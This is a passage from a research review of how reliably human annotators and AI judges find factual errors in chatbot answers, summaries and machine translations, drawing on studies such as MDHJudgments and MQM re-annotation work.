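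Anyone publishing a detector score also has to report the unit. In an illustration by Belikova and Rykov, the same detector output scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks cover characters, words, names or sentences. They propose a more forgiving score that gives full credit to a mark lying inside the reference span, so a detector that marks "1899" is not penalized when the reference marks "in 1899". But a detector could also get a perfect score by highlighting one character of every error, so they recommend reporting the score together with a measure of overlap.

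Marking small units lets developers reward each sentence or phrase separately during training, but annotators' disagreements about boundaries then become part of the training signal. (A later section covers experiments with such rewards.) Having annotators rewrite the answer is useful if developers also want a corrected version to train on, but not every word the annotators delete is false.

Changing the size of the marked unit would not have fixed the disagreement over the "misleading" category in the data-to-text study. Annotators would first need a more precise test of what counts as misleading, such as naming the false conclusion a reader would draw. If they still disagreed, a soft label would be more informative than a yes or no.

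## How many factual errors do annotators miss?

Annotators can miss most of the factual errors in a long answer, even when they agree with each other about most of the text. In one study of medical answers, each annotator found about one in five of the errors that later reviewers confirmed. People do much better on short texts with obvious mistakes, and they seem to do worse when an answer sounds confident.

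To measure what annotators miss, researchers need a more complete list of errors than the annotators' own. They can search the same text again with more people or with software, or plant errors and check whether annotators find them. A second search can miss errors too, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

### A second look at medical answers

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) searched the same text again. Their dataset, MDHJudgments, contains 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The answers came from three models, and the researchers prompted one of them, GPT-4.1, to put a factual error into each of its 140 answers. The dataset's error rate therefore doesn't estimate how often chatbots make errors.

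The first-pass annotators were eight medical professionals, six students training for medical careers and six AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole and then checked each section, meaning the text between two line breaks. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical professionals could rely on what they already knew. All annotators were told in the guidelines to expect many, if not most, sections to be accurate.

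At least two people checked each of 1,741 sections that contained claims. Pairs of annotators gave the same label about 85% of the time, but alpha was only about 0.15 because nearly all the agreement was on sections where both found no error. Annotators disagreed about 402 sections and unanimously marked an error in only six.

Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors and sent 834 sections for adjudication, a further review to settle doubtful cases. These included the 402 disputed sections, 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged, and 35 in which everyone seemed to have missed a planted error. Medical experts judged each section from their own knowledge, then read the annotators' and GPT-5's comments. Separately, people who had passed a fact-checking test looked for published evidence. The experts found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. In 35% of the judgements they made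 before reading any comments, the experts reported an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

The first-pass annotators had a precision of 87% and a recall of 21% against the experts' verdicts, and a precision of 75% and a recall of 20% against the fact-checkers' verdicts. When they marked an error they were usually right, but they missed about four in five errors. Recall against the experts' verdicts was 37% for the AI researchers, 22% for the students and 12% for the medical professionals. This ranking is uncertain because the groups checked different sections, but the professionals may have done worst because they didn't have to look anything up.

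One answer listed ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, as a cause of greasy stools. GPT-5 flagged this because the disease is limited to the colon and doesn't usually cause them. The medical expert saw no error at first, but after reading GPT-5's comment wrote "I was initially wrong" and changed the verdict to a major error.

### How firm is the 21%?

The adjudicators often disagreed as well. Two medical experts gave the same label to 81% of the 114 sections that both reviewed. Both found an error in 90 sections, neither did in two, and they disagreed on 22. Almost nine in ten of their labels were "error", so they would have agreed on about 80% of sections by chance, and alpha was only 0.05. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections. All these sections were doubtful cases, so adjudicators might agree more on ordinary text.

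Adjudicators could choose the same label and still disagree about the facts. According to one answer, people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the usual calories. Both adjudicators, a fact-checker and a medical expert, marked the section as wrong, partly because of other claims in it. But the fact-checker cited a hospital guide that puts the need at 30–50% more than usual for many teenagers, while the medical expert wrote that many children do need two to three times the usual amount.

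True recall may have been below 21%, because nobody adjudicated the sections where neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had marked an error, except for a few with planted errors. Any other errors in those sections count as correct text.

The study's design could also have made recall look too low. Experts who had found no error, or who wanted to do more research, had to say what they would conclude if the comments were correct. About a quarter of their error verdicts came from this step, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have led them to record an error that didn't exist. The fact-checkers had to look for evidence and arrived at almost the same recall, but they had read the comments too.

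The experts also used a wider definition of an error than the first-pass annotators. Their instructions counted a nonexistent publication as a minor error, while the first-pass annotators didn't have to check references. The first-pass guidelines also didn't treat missing information as a factual error. Of the sections the experts judged wrong, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information. If these sections didn't overlap and the first-pass annotators marked none of them, excluding them would raise recall from 21% to about 37% (0.21 ÷ 0.57). The annotators would still have missed most of the remaining wrong sections, so the wider definition can't by itself explain the low recall.

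### Why annotators can agree and still miss errors

A simple formula shows how people who miss so much can agree on 85% of sections. Suppose a share p of the sections contains an error. Each annotator marks a section that has an error with probability s (sensitivity, or recall) and leaves a correct one unmarked with probability c (specificity). If annotators make their mistakes independently, then

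agreement = p(s² + (1 − s)²) + (1 − p)(c² + (1 − c)²)

The p term covers sections with an error, which both annotators may mark or both may miss. The 1 − p term covers correct sections, which both may pass or both may wrongly mark.

The following estimate uses Cecil and Freedman's figures but is not their own. The experts judged 692 sections wrong out of the 1,730 in the set of labels that includes their verdicts, so p is about 0.4. Recall gives an s of 0.21, and a precision of 87% then implies a c of about 0.98. The predicted agreement is 0.4 × 0.668 + 0.6 × 0.961, or about 84%. The formula also predicts that both annotators will mark an error in about 2% of sections, both will pass 83%, and they will split on 16%. The observed shares were 2%, 82% and 16%.

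The estimate of p is rough because some of the 692 sections had only one first-pass annotator. Dividing 692 by all 2,161 sections with claims gives a p of 0.32 and a predicted agreement of 87%.

The close match only weakly supports the formula, because people who each marked a tenth of the sections at random would agree on 82% of them. Alpha is a better test. The formula implies an alpha of about 0.10, somewhat below the observed 0.15, so annotators may have found the same errors slightly more often than independent readers would, perhaps because some errors are easier to see.

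In this estimate, both annotators miss an error in 25% of all sections, so about three in ten of the sections that both pass are wrong. Raw agreement gives no warning of this. With p and c unchanged, annotators who find 79% of the errors agree exactly as often as those who find 21%:

| Errors each annotator finds | Raw agreement | Kappa | Sections where both miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 84% | 0.10 | 25% |
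| 50% | 78% | 0.33 | 10% |
| 79% | 84% | 0.65 | 2% |
| 95% | 94% | 0.87 | 0.1% |

Kappa separates the two groups here only because the formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. If two people both miss the same half of the errors, their kappa can still be high. The freelancers who checked story summaries for Subbiah and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.85, but the researchers concluded that any single method of human checking was likely to miss inconsistencies.

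### How missed errors distort a detector's score

Incomplete labels can make a good detector look useless. Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5's flags against three sets of labels:

| Labels treated as correct | Sections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous first-pass labels | 1,339 | 2% | 83% |
| The same, plus medical experts' verdicts | 1,730 | 90% | 71% |
| The same, plus fact-checkers' verdicts | 1,688 | 90% | 80% |

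The unanimous labels include only six errors. GPT-5 found five of them, and all its other flags in those sections counted as false alarms. A developer with only these labels would probably have rejected GPT-5 as a detector.

The contrast is more extreme than most datasets would produce, because the unanimous labels leave out the 402 sections on which annotators disagreed. GPT-5 also had an advantage once the adjudicators' verdicts were in, since they had reviewed its flags. If a new detector finds an error that nobody else has flagged, the labels count it as a false alarm. In fresh runs scored against the experts' verdicts, GPT-5's median precision was 82% and its median recall 67%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 83% and 59%. Both still found about three times as many of the known errors as the average first-pass annotator. (A later section discusses whether AI systems can replace annotators.)

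### Missed errors in other datasets

Cecil and Freedman also applied their method to MedExpert, a separate collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Medical experts reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the original annotators had left unmarked, and judged 51 (78%) to be wrong. Some errors were minor, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus. Others could do harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the test.

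The 78% doesn't measure MedExpert's recall, because the experts reviewed only sections where GPT-5 and the original labels disagreed. They also used a broader definition of error than MedExpert had. The experts rejected some of the original labels too, finding no error in 27 of 59 sections that the original annotators had marked and GPT-5 had not.

Annotators have missed errors in summaries too. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, and the researchers decided which were real. They found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries, or about 26%.

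Annotators also showed high precision but low recall in a different kind of task. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as being male or vegetarian. When the researchers revisited sentences on which people and a language model disagreed, the original labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but recall was often around 0.5. Recall was probably higher across the whole dataset, since the disputed sentences would include many of the labels that annotators missed.

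Annotators are not always this precise. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, only 45.3% of the 108 human marks checked were correct. In a study by Schmidtová and colleagues, hotel experts rejected more than half of the crowdworkers' marks they reviewed. Annotators in both studies were looking for several kinds of fault, some of which were open to interpretation.

### High ratings for answers with errors

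A rating of a whole answer is an even poorer guide to its errors. In MDHJudgments, the correlation between an answer's accuracy rating and the share of its sections with an error was −0.39, where −1 would mean the rating falls in exact proportion as errors increase. Most of the longer answers with the highest rating had an error in at least one section, and several had errors in more than half their sections. When every section of a one- or two-section answer was wrong, the most common rating was "fully accurate".

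One explanation is that people judge an answer by its general quality. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Averaging Bias* on four collections of summaries. Under the usual rule, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful to its source. The researchers had five language models judge every sentence, then checked whether this strict rule or the average of the verdicts better matched the human label for the whole summary. The average matched better for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

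Wrong flags from the AI judges could produce the same pattern, because one wrongly flagged sentence distorts the strict rule more than the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore labelled 492 sentences by hand and concluded that the judges were accurate enough for the comparison. They also reviewed sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had called faithful. Between 50% and 89% of these sentences were unfaithful, depending on the collection, although each percentage comes from fewer than 30 sentences.

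### Planted errors

When researchers plant errors in a text, they know in advance which errors annotators should find. Annotators' results vary widely and seem to depend heavily on how hard the errors are to spot.

In one such test, Gertz and colleagues put common mistakes into 200 radiology reports, including omissions, spelling errors and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the mistakes and less senior doctors caught 80.0%, according to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. The annotators in the study by Krishna and colleagues, who judged single clauses against a story, were similarly accurate. Both groups checked a limited text for a specific kind of mistake, while someone checking a medical chatbot's answer has to question every claim in it.

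Programmers had more trouble with errors that people had designed to be subtle. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the code. They spent about 50 minutes on each answer, but language models caught substantially more of the bugs. The researchers thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, but also because they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard.

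The same study found signs of missed errors in ChatGPT's real training data. McAleese and colleagues took answers that one annotator had rated "flawless" and asked a model to criticise them. When the model reported a problem, contractors who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without the criticism, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the model reported a problem, and these probably had more faults to begin with. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) had also found that a model's criticism helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, both natural ones and ones that writers had planted to mislead.

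A good score on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on a model's answers to questions about databases. The checks that relied on an AI judge stopped 70–90% of the answers with planted errors, but the whole system stopped only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The test involved no people, so it can't show how large the gap would be for annotators. Planted errors could also be harder to find than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues thought this was true of the bugs they studied, but their comparison included only natural bugs that an annotator had already caught.

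### Confident wording

A confident tone can make errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either cautiously or with authority. The crowdworkers who checked the answers did not see these instructions. The researchers also checked a sample themselves to estimate how many answers actually contained a factual error. The table leaves out refusals.

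| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported fewer errors as the answers became more assertive, while the researchers found more. Even if every answer the crowdworkers flagged was wrong, they would have caught only about 57% of the faulty cautious answers and 9% of the faulty assertive ones.

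The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers checked only 300 answers, about 60 in each of five styles (the other two used simple or complex language), and they acknowledge that their own labels may be biased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. That could explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but it makes the crowdworkers' reports of more errors harder to explain.

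The crowdworkers may have let their overall impression of an answer affect their judgement of its facts. Hosking and colleagues also showed them some answers to a different question and told them to judge the facts regardless of the request, but the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these answers. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable annotators would reduce this effect. The first-pass annotators in MDHJudgments had detailed definitions with examples, and many had medical training, but they still missed most of the errors that the adjudicators confirmed.

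## Do experts mark errors more reliably than crowdworkers?

Experts notice faults that crowdworkers overlook, but two experts often mark different errors in the same text. Part of the experts' advantage may come from spending longer on each text. The best evidence is from machine translation, where researchers have given the same translations to different groups. Medical studies have mostly used experts alone, so they show how consistent experts are but not whether other people would do worse.

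### How professionals and crowdworkers judge translations

Translation researchers often mark errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator compares each segment (a sentence or paragraph) with the original, highlights the errors, and gives each one a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. In the version used in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), most minor errors add 1 point to a segment's score and most major errors add 5, so lower scores are better. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the worst.

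Freitag and colleagues collected ten translations of each of about 1,400 English and 2,000 Chinese segments. Most of the translations were by machines, and a few were by people. Six professionals per language pair marked errors using MQM. Six others and a group of crowdworkers only rated each segment from 0 to 6.

The crowdworkers barely distinguished between the translations. For English to German, their average ratings ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16. The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers put one human version, a deliberately free paraphrase, below two machine systems. For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers rated a machine translation highest. The crowdworkers gave one rating per segment and the professionals gave three, which makes the crowd averages noisier but doesn't explain why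 they were so high. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a similar result from an earlier project covering 11 languages, in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did.

Professionals who only gave ratings ranked the systems in nearly the same order as those who marked errors. The ranking therefore depended more on who evaluated the systems than on whether they marked errors or gave ratings.

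These results concern systems from 2020. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), expert translators compared seven machine translations from 2024 with a human translation. They rated two of the machine translations as more accurate than the human one, but found the human one the most fluent.

### Knowledge, training and time

An expert may know the subject better than a crowdworker, have more training in the marking scheme, or take more time. The 0-to-6 ratings come closest to isolating the effect of subject knowledge, because both groups used the same simple scale. But the professionals may also have read more carefully.

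Error Span Annotation (ESA) needs less training than MQM. Annotators mark each error as minor or major without choosing a category, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. WMT, the annual conference that runs the field's main competition, now uses ESA on a large scale. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 383 annotators and 561,481 marked spans in that year's evaluation.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced ESA in *Error Span Annotation* and tested it on German translations from the 2023 conference. Eight bilingual speakers marked 0.45 errors per segment, and ten translators with the same instructions marked 1.00. This fits the idea that professional knowledge helps, although the groups came from different vendors. But ten professionals with MQM experience marked only 0.53 errors per segment using MQM, while the professionals who had done the conference's own MQM evaluation had marked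 3.37. Evidently, people experienced with the same scheme can still mark very different numbers of errors.

Kocmi and colleagues also replaced parts of some translations with random words. The MQM professionals marked these passages 76% of the time and the ESA annotators 56%. The ESA annotators could also respond by lowering the overall score, which they did in 86% of cases.

Popov and colleagues compared three groups of annotators on the same English-to-Russian translations. The first was the conference's own annotators. The second was an in-house group of native Russian speakers with advanced English, who were trained in ESA but didn't need a translation degree or professional experience. The third was 13 professional translators, who used a more detailed scheme called RATE.

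| Annotators | Scheme | Median time per segment | Errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house | ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators | RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The largest jump is between the first two groups, which used nearly the same protocol. The in-house annotators marked five times as many errors, although they were not professional translators. They also spent more than four times as long, had stricter language requirements and saw extra examples of errors in Russian, and any of these could explain the difference.

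The professionals marked 40% more errors than the in-house group, but almost the same number of major errors. They also had to categorise each error, grade it on a five-point scale and leave a comment, which probably explains some of the extra time they took. Nobody checked whether the additional marks were correct. Some were for faults described in the instructions as negligible or arguable.

The two groups often marked different errors. The professionals found 65% of the errors the in-house group marked, and the in-house group found 52% of those the professionals marked. When two in-house annotators marked the same text, the overlap was 59%, so a professional and an in-house annotator differed about as much as two in-house annotators did. Only one professional marked each segment, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely two professionals would agree.

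The professionals also found 90% of the errors that the conference annotators marked, but this figure is inflated because the formula counts a segment as 100% found if the conference annotators marked nothing in it. If they marked nothing in half the segments, for instance, the professionals would have found only 80% of the errors in the other half.

*Beyond Prompts* (2026) is better suited to isolating professional knowledge. Its 35 expert translators and 82 assessors received the same RATE training materials, but only the experts had to pass a translation-editing test. A difference between the groups would therefore be more likely to come from selection and experience.

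People can also gain relevant knowledge outside a profession, which may be why participants without a computing background deleted more text in the rewriting experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues.

### A second look by the same expert

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of time. Professional translators reviewed marks already on a text and could delete, change or add to them. Sometimes the marks were the translator's own from an earlier round, so the reviewer's knowledge and training were the same both times. The reviewers weren't told whose marks they were.

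| Change, as a share of the earlier marks | Own marks, Chinese–English | Own marks, English–German | Colleague's marks, Chinese–English | Colleague's marks, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 11% | 10% | 25% | 21% |
| Changed | 8% | 6% | 13% | 12% |
| Kept unchanged | 81% | 83% | 62% | 67% |
| Added | 30% | 41% | 59% | 55% |

When translators reviewed their own work, they added three to four times as many marks as they deleted. For every 100 marks in the first round of English–German, they kept about 90 in some form and added 41. The first round therefore produced only about 69% of the final marks, compared with about 75% for Chinese–English.

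At least some of the marks that reviewers added were probably real errors that the translators had missed, because review brought different people's marks closer together. Character-level F1 was 0.31 to 0.35 between two first rounds and 0.36 to 0.39 between two reviewed sets of marks. Random extra marks would have raised F1 only slightly, because most of the text was unmarked. Some reviewers may still have added marks because they thought the task required it.

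Reviewers can also accept mistaken annotations. Riley and colleagues planted false "major" errors on words that none of the three original annotators had marked. On average, reviewers left 13% of these unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. The medians were lower, at 9% and 14%, but one reviewer kept 79%.

### Experts disagree with each other and with themselves

Experts can also give different answers when they repeat a task from scratch. Kocmi and colleagues had their MQM professionals annotate the same documents again after two months. Only 29% of the errors overlapped with an error from the other round, and only 17% also matched it in severity.

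This is far below the 83% of their own English–German marks that the translators in the re-annotation study kept unchanged. Those translators could see their earlier marks, while Kocmi's professionals had to find the errors again. The studies used different people and texts, but the gap suggests that experts overlook many errors they would accept if someone pointed them out. Another possible reason for the gap is that people tend to leave existing marks alone, as the planted errors show.

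In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), two professional evaluators each compared five English translations of the same Japanese text. The same evaluator sometimes marked an expression as an error in one translation but not in another.

Agreement between different experts is also modest. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) found a span F1 of 0.51 between rounds of professional MQM marking, even though any overlap counted as a match. When severity also had to match, F1 was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. In a separate set of web texts, agreement on overall MQM scores was close to zero or negative for English-to-Hindi and English-to-Thai translations. The researchers suspect one of the two rounds was faulty in these cases.

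Egyptian Arabic was the one striking exception, with an alpha above 0.90 for ESA scores. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and annotators were told to give any translation in the wrong variety a score of zero. Noticing the wrong variety is much easier than finding subtle errors, so this high agreement is weak evidence of how well the annotators would do on ordinary translations.

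### Medical students checking patient summaries

The most detailed agreement figures for medical span marking come from Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. Two sixth-year medical students working in a hospital marked unsupported facts in 200 summaries for patients leaving hospital. Doctors wrote 100 of the summaries and language models wrote the other 100. The students' only evidence about each patient was a short account of the hospital stay, but they could accept general medical advice that the account didn't mention.

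The students first trained on 12 examples, discussing their differences on ten of them. They then marked the summaries separately and agreed on a final list.

| Measure | Doctors' summaries | Models' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported facts per summary, final list | 2.86 | 1.14 |
| Share of these that both students had marked | 54% | 59% |
| Alpha, number of marks per summary | 0.63 | 0.83 |
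| Span F1, ignoring category | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Span F1, same category | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Alpha was higher for the models' summaries, although span F1 was slightly lower. One reason may be that the five models differed a great deal. The worst produced 2.6 unsupported facts per summary and the best 0.4, and alpha tends to rise when texts differ more in their number of errors. (Many of the "errors" in the doctors' summaries were probably true facts recorded elsewhere in the patient's file.)

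The overlap between the students also gives a rough estimate of how many errors they both missed:

estimated total = errors A found × errors B found ÷ errors both found

For the doctors' summaries, the two students had found an average of 2.02 and 2.39 of the errors on the final list per summary, including 1.55 that both found. The estimated total is 2.02 × 2.39 ÷ 1.55, or 3.11 errors per summary. The final list had 2.86, so it would be missing about 8%. For the models' summaries, it would be missing about 5%. The formula assumes that the students missed errors independently. If both tended to overlook the same difficult errors, the true totals would be higher.

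Even so, the students seem to have missed far fewer errors than the first-pass annotators in MDHJudgments. Their task was much narrower, because they compared a summary of about 110 words with a source of about 550. Medical training did not guarantee good results in MDHJudgments. The medical professionals found a smaller share of the errors than the AI researchers did, and the medical adjudicators agreed little more than chance would predict.

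Newer clinical datasets add little evidence on how well annotators agree. Cecil and Freedman note that most answers in MedExpert and a similar collection, MedVAL, have a single annotator, while a small sample have more. For a 2025 dataset, Hegselmann and others used several annotators but published only their consensus. Testing whether medical training helps would require giving doctors and laypeople the same texts, sources and amount of time.

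### What expert marks cost

Expert marking costs more because experts have higher hourly rates and often take longer. Kocmi and colleagues paid MQM professionals twice as much per hour as ESA annotators, and the professionals took 49 seconds per segment instead of 34, so each segment cost almost three times as much. Yet when used to rank translation systems, both methods matched the conference's own MQM evaluation on 95% of system pairs.

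The gap was wider in the Russian study, where the translators earned twice as much per hour as the in-house annotators and took about 2.6 times as long. Each segment therefore cost about five times as much, and each marked error three to four times as much, though these estimates are rough because they use median times. In the medical study, the two students each spent about 70 hours on 200 summaries. They took 12 to 18 minutes per summary before discussing their differences.

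Having several less expensive annotators mark each text may sometimes be better value than hiring one professional. At the Russian study's rates, three in-house annotators would cost about 60% as much as one professional translator. Popov and colleagues had three in-house annotators mark every segment and found that averaging their scores brought the ranking of systems slightly closer to the professionals' ranking. For a project that needs the errors themselves, it would be more useful to measure how many of the professionals' errors the three annotators found between them.

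## Can AI systems help annotators or replace them?

AI systems mark errors far more cheaply than people do, and in some tasks their marks are correct about as often as crowdworkers'. They don't yet match professional translators, and their suggestions can mislead annotators. Most of the models in the studies below date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### AI systems as annotators

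The broadest comparison of AI and human annotators is *LLMs as Span Annotators*, which first appeared in 2025 and was published in workshop proceedings in March 2026. The researchers gave six models the guidelines written for human annotators and had the models mark errors in texts generated from data, errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles. The resulting dataset contains more than 40,000 annotations by models and people.

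Overall, the models agreed only moderately with people. On the texts generated from data, the best models agreed with the annotators about as well as two people agreed with each other. On propaganda, the highest gamma for any model was 0.16, compared with 0.31 between the experts who marked the articles.

The researchers then judged a sample of the marks themselves, without knowing which model had made each one. They found 49.5% of 216 model marks correct, compared with 45.3% of human marks. The comparison is imperfect because half the model marks came from the propaganda task, while all the human marks came from the texts generated from data. The check also did not measure how many errors the models or the people missed.

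The difference in cost is much clearer. Crowdworkers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model, cost $3.60.

Professional translators are harder to match. In an October 2026 study, Almaghout and colleagues compared four models with separate rounds of human marking. The table gives the F1 scores.

| What had to match | Two human rounds | Models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap, 2023 translations | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
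| Overlap and "major" severity, 2023 | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Overlap and "minor" severity, 2023 | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Any overlap, 2025 translations | 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| Characters, 2025 translations | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.18 |

The models came closest to people on major errors and did much worse on minor ones. At least 80% of the character positions they gave didn't match the text they had quoted, so the researchers searched for the quoted text instead. The researchers had switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in three of the four models, which may have lowered the scores. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, reasoning models did better than other models, with 56.4% of their marks correct.

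Models also differ greatly in how much they mark. In the hotel-summary study by Schmidtová and colleagues, the two sets of crowdworkers marked 144 and 161 spans for hotels with short descriptions. In the same summaries, GPT-4o marked 298 spans, often for nonsensical reasons, while Google's Gemma 3 marked only 93. o3-mini marked far too little, but its marks were accurate. The models marked even more when the researchers told them to be more lenient.

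Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no model reached the level of agreement between people, but their figures include one exception. For short descriptions, GPT-4o's overlap with the two sets of human marks gave F1 scores of 0.27 and 0.29, while the two human sets scored 0.28 against each other. The agreement between people was a low standard, however, since most of the crowdworkers had failed attention checks that Gemma 3 and o3-mini passed.

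### Why agreement with people is a poor test

A model can lose points for finding errors that annotators missed, as GPT-5 did on MDHJudgments. This can also lead a developer to choose the wrong detector. Suppose a long text contains 100 errors. Two annotators each mark 50 of them and nothing else, and 40 of the errors they mark are the same because those are easy to see. The table shows how several sets of marks score against the first annotator's.

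| Who made the marks | Real errors found | F1 against the first annotator |
|---|---|---|
| The second annotator | 50 | 0.80 |
| A perfect detector | 100 | 0.67 |
| A detector that finds only the 40 easy errors | 40 | 0.89 |

A developer who chose the detector that agrees best with people would pick the one that misses 60 errors. The perfect detector would also score lower on agreement than a second annotator who misses half of them.

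The result depends on whether people miss the same errors. If the two annotators had only 25 finds in common, as chance would predict, their F1 would be 0.50, below the perfect detector's unchanged 0.67. A model can therefore score above or below human agreement for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Almaghout and colleagues similarly warn that when people agree poorly with each other, a model's higher agreement with them does not show that it is a good substitute.

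This problem affected the comparison in *LLMs as Span Annotators*. When the researchers judged a model's marks correct, those marks still overlapped with human marks by only 51%, and by 24% when the category also had to match. Models can find errors that people miss, but Cecil and Freedman conclude that a judge such as GPT-5 complements annotators rather than replacing them.

Newer models agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other when they only have to judge a single claim or sentence. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people judged whether the evidence supported claims made by AI search systems, and they agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims. Several models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with one of these people on 80.4% to 90.2% of 102 claims. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this person had accepted, which the researchers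 attribute to the model's stricter reading of the rule against overstatement. The agreement score alone can't show whether the model was too strict or the person too lenient.

A model's size also affects how often it agrees with human annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of summary sentences, depending on the collection. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

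### Correcting an AI system's marks

An AI system can also mark the text first and leave people to correct it. GenAudit, a tool of this kind, compares a summary with its source, highlights unsupported text, suggests corrections and shows the evidence for the rest. *GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the tool helps people find errors planted in summaries of news articles. Given three minutes per summary, people found 62.2% of the wrong words on their own and 79.4% with the tool.

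The experiment covered only 96 summaries, half of them checked with the tool's help, and only four annotators, chosen as the best of 23 candidates. The time limit probably favoured the tool, because people working without the tool had to find the relevant part of the article themselves. The researchers report only recall, so we can't tell whether the tool also led people to mark more correct text as wrong.

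In a separate evaluation, two annotators corrected the same 989 sentences after GenAudit had checked them. Their agreement on which words to remove or replace had a kappa of 0.63. Both annotators saw the same suggestions and could accept the same wrong ones, so this figure isn't comparable with agreement between people who start from unmarked text.

The annotators' corrections were also used to score GenAudit. By that standard, it highlighted about 40% of the wrong words, and 95% of the words it highlighted were indeed wrong. If the annotators also overlooked some of the errors that GenAudit missed, it actually highlighted less than 40% of the wrong words.

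Two translation studies tested the same arrangement with professionals. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), a system built on GPT-4 marked likely errors in German translations before the translators began. The translators finished with 1.63 marks per segment, compared with 0.45 in an earlier group that worked without AI. But the AI had already supplied 1.51 marks per segment, and the time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52.

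Where the AI had marked nothing, the translators usually added nothing. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI caught most errors, but translators who simply trusted it would have behaved the same way. Riley and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the AI caught most errors. In their study of news translations from the same 2023 competition, professionals working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as two automatic systems did, including the one Zouhar and colleagues had used.

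The professionals in that study kept about half of the AI's marks unchanged, and for every 100 AI marks they added 174 new ones in Chinese–English and 202 in English–German. Their marks were closer to a carefully reviewed set than marks made from scratch, except in one comparison, which was a tie. However, starting from the AI's marks saved only 12% of their time in Chinese–English and 2% in English–German.

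Zouhar and colleagues also suggest that annotators could skip segments in which the AI finds no errors. This would cut the cost by up to 24% and barely change the ranking of translation systems. It would work poorly for training data or detector tests, because any error the AI missed in those segments would stay unmarked.

### Dividing the work by confidence

Another option is to let the AI decide the cases it is sure about and give people the rest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. For each sentence, the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers counted as the correct label.

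The researchers' AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and used the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

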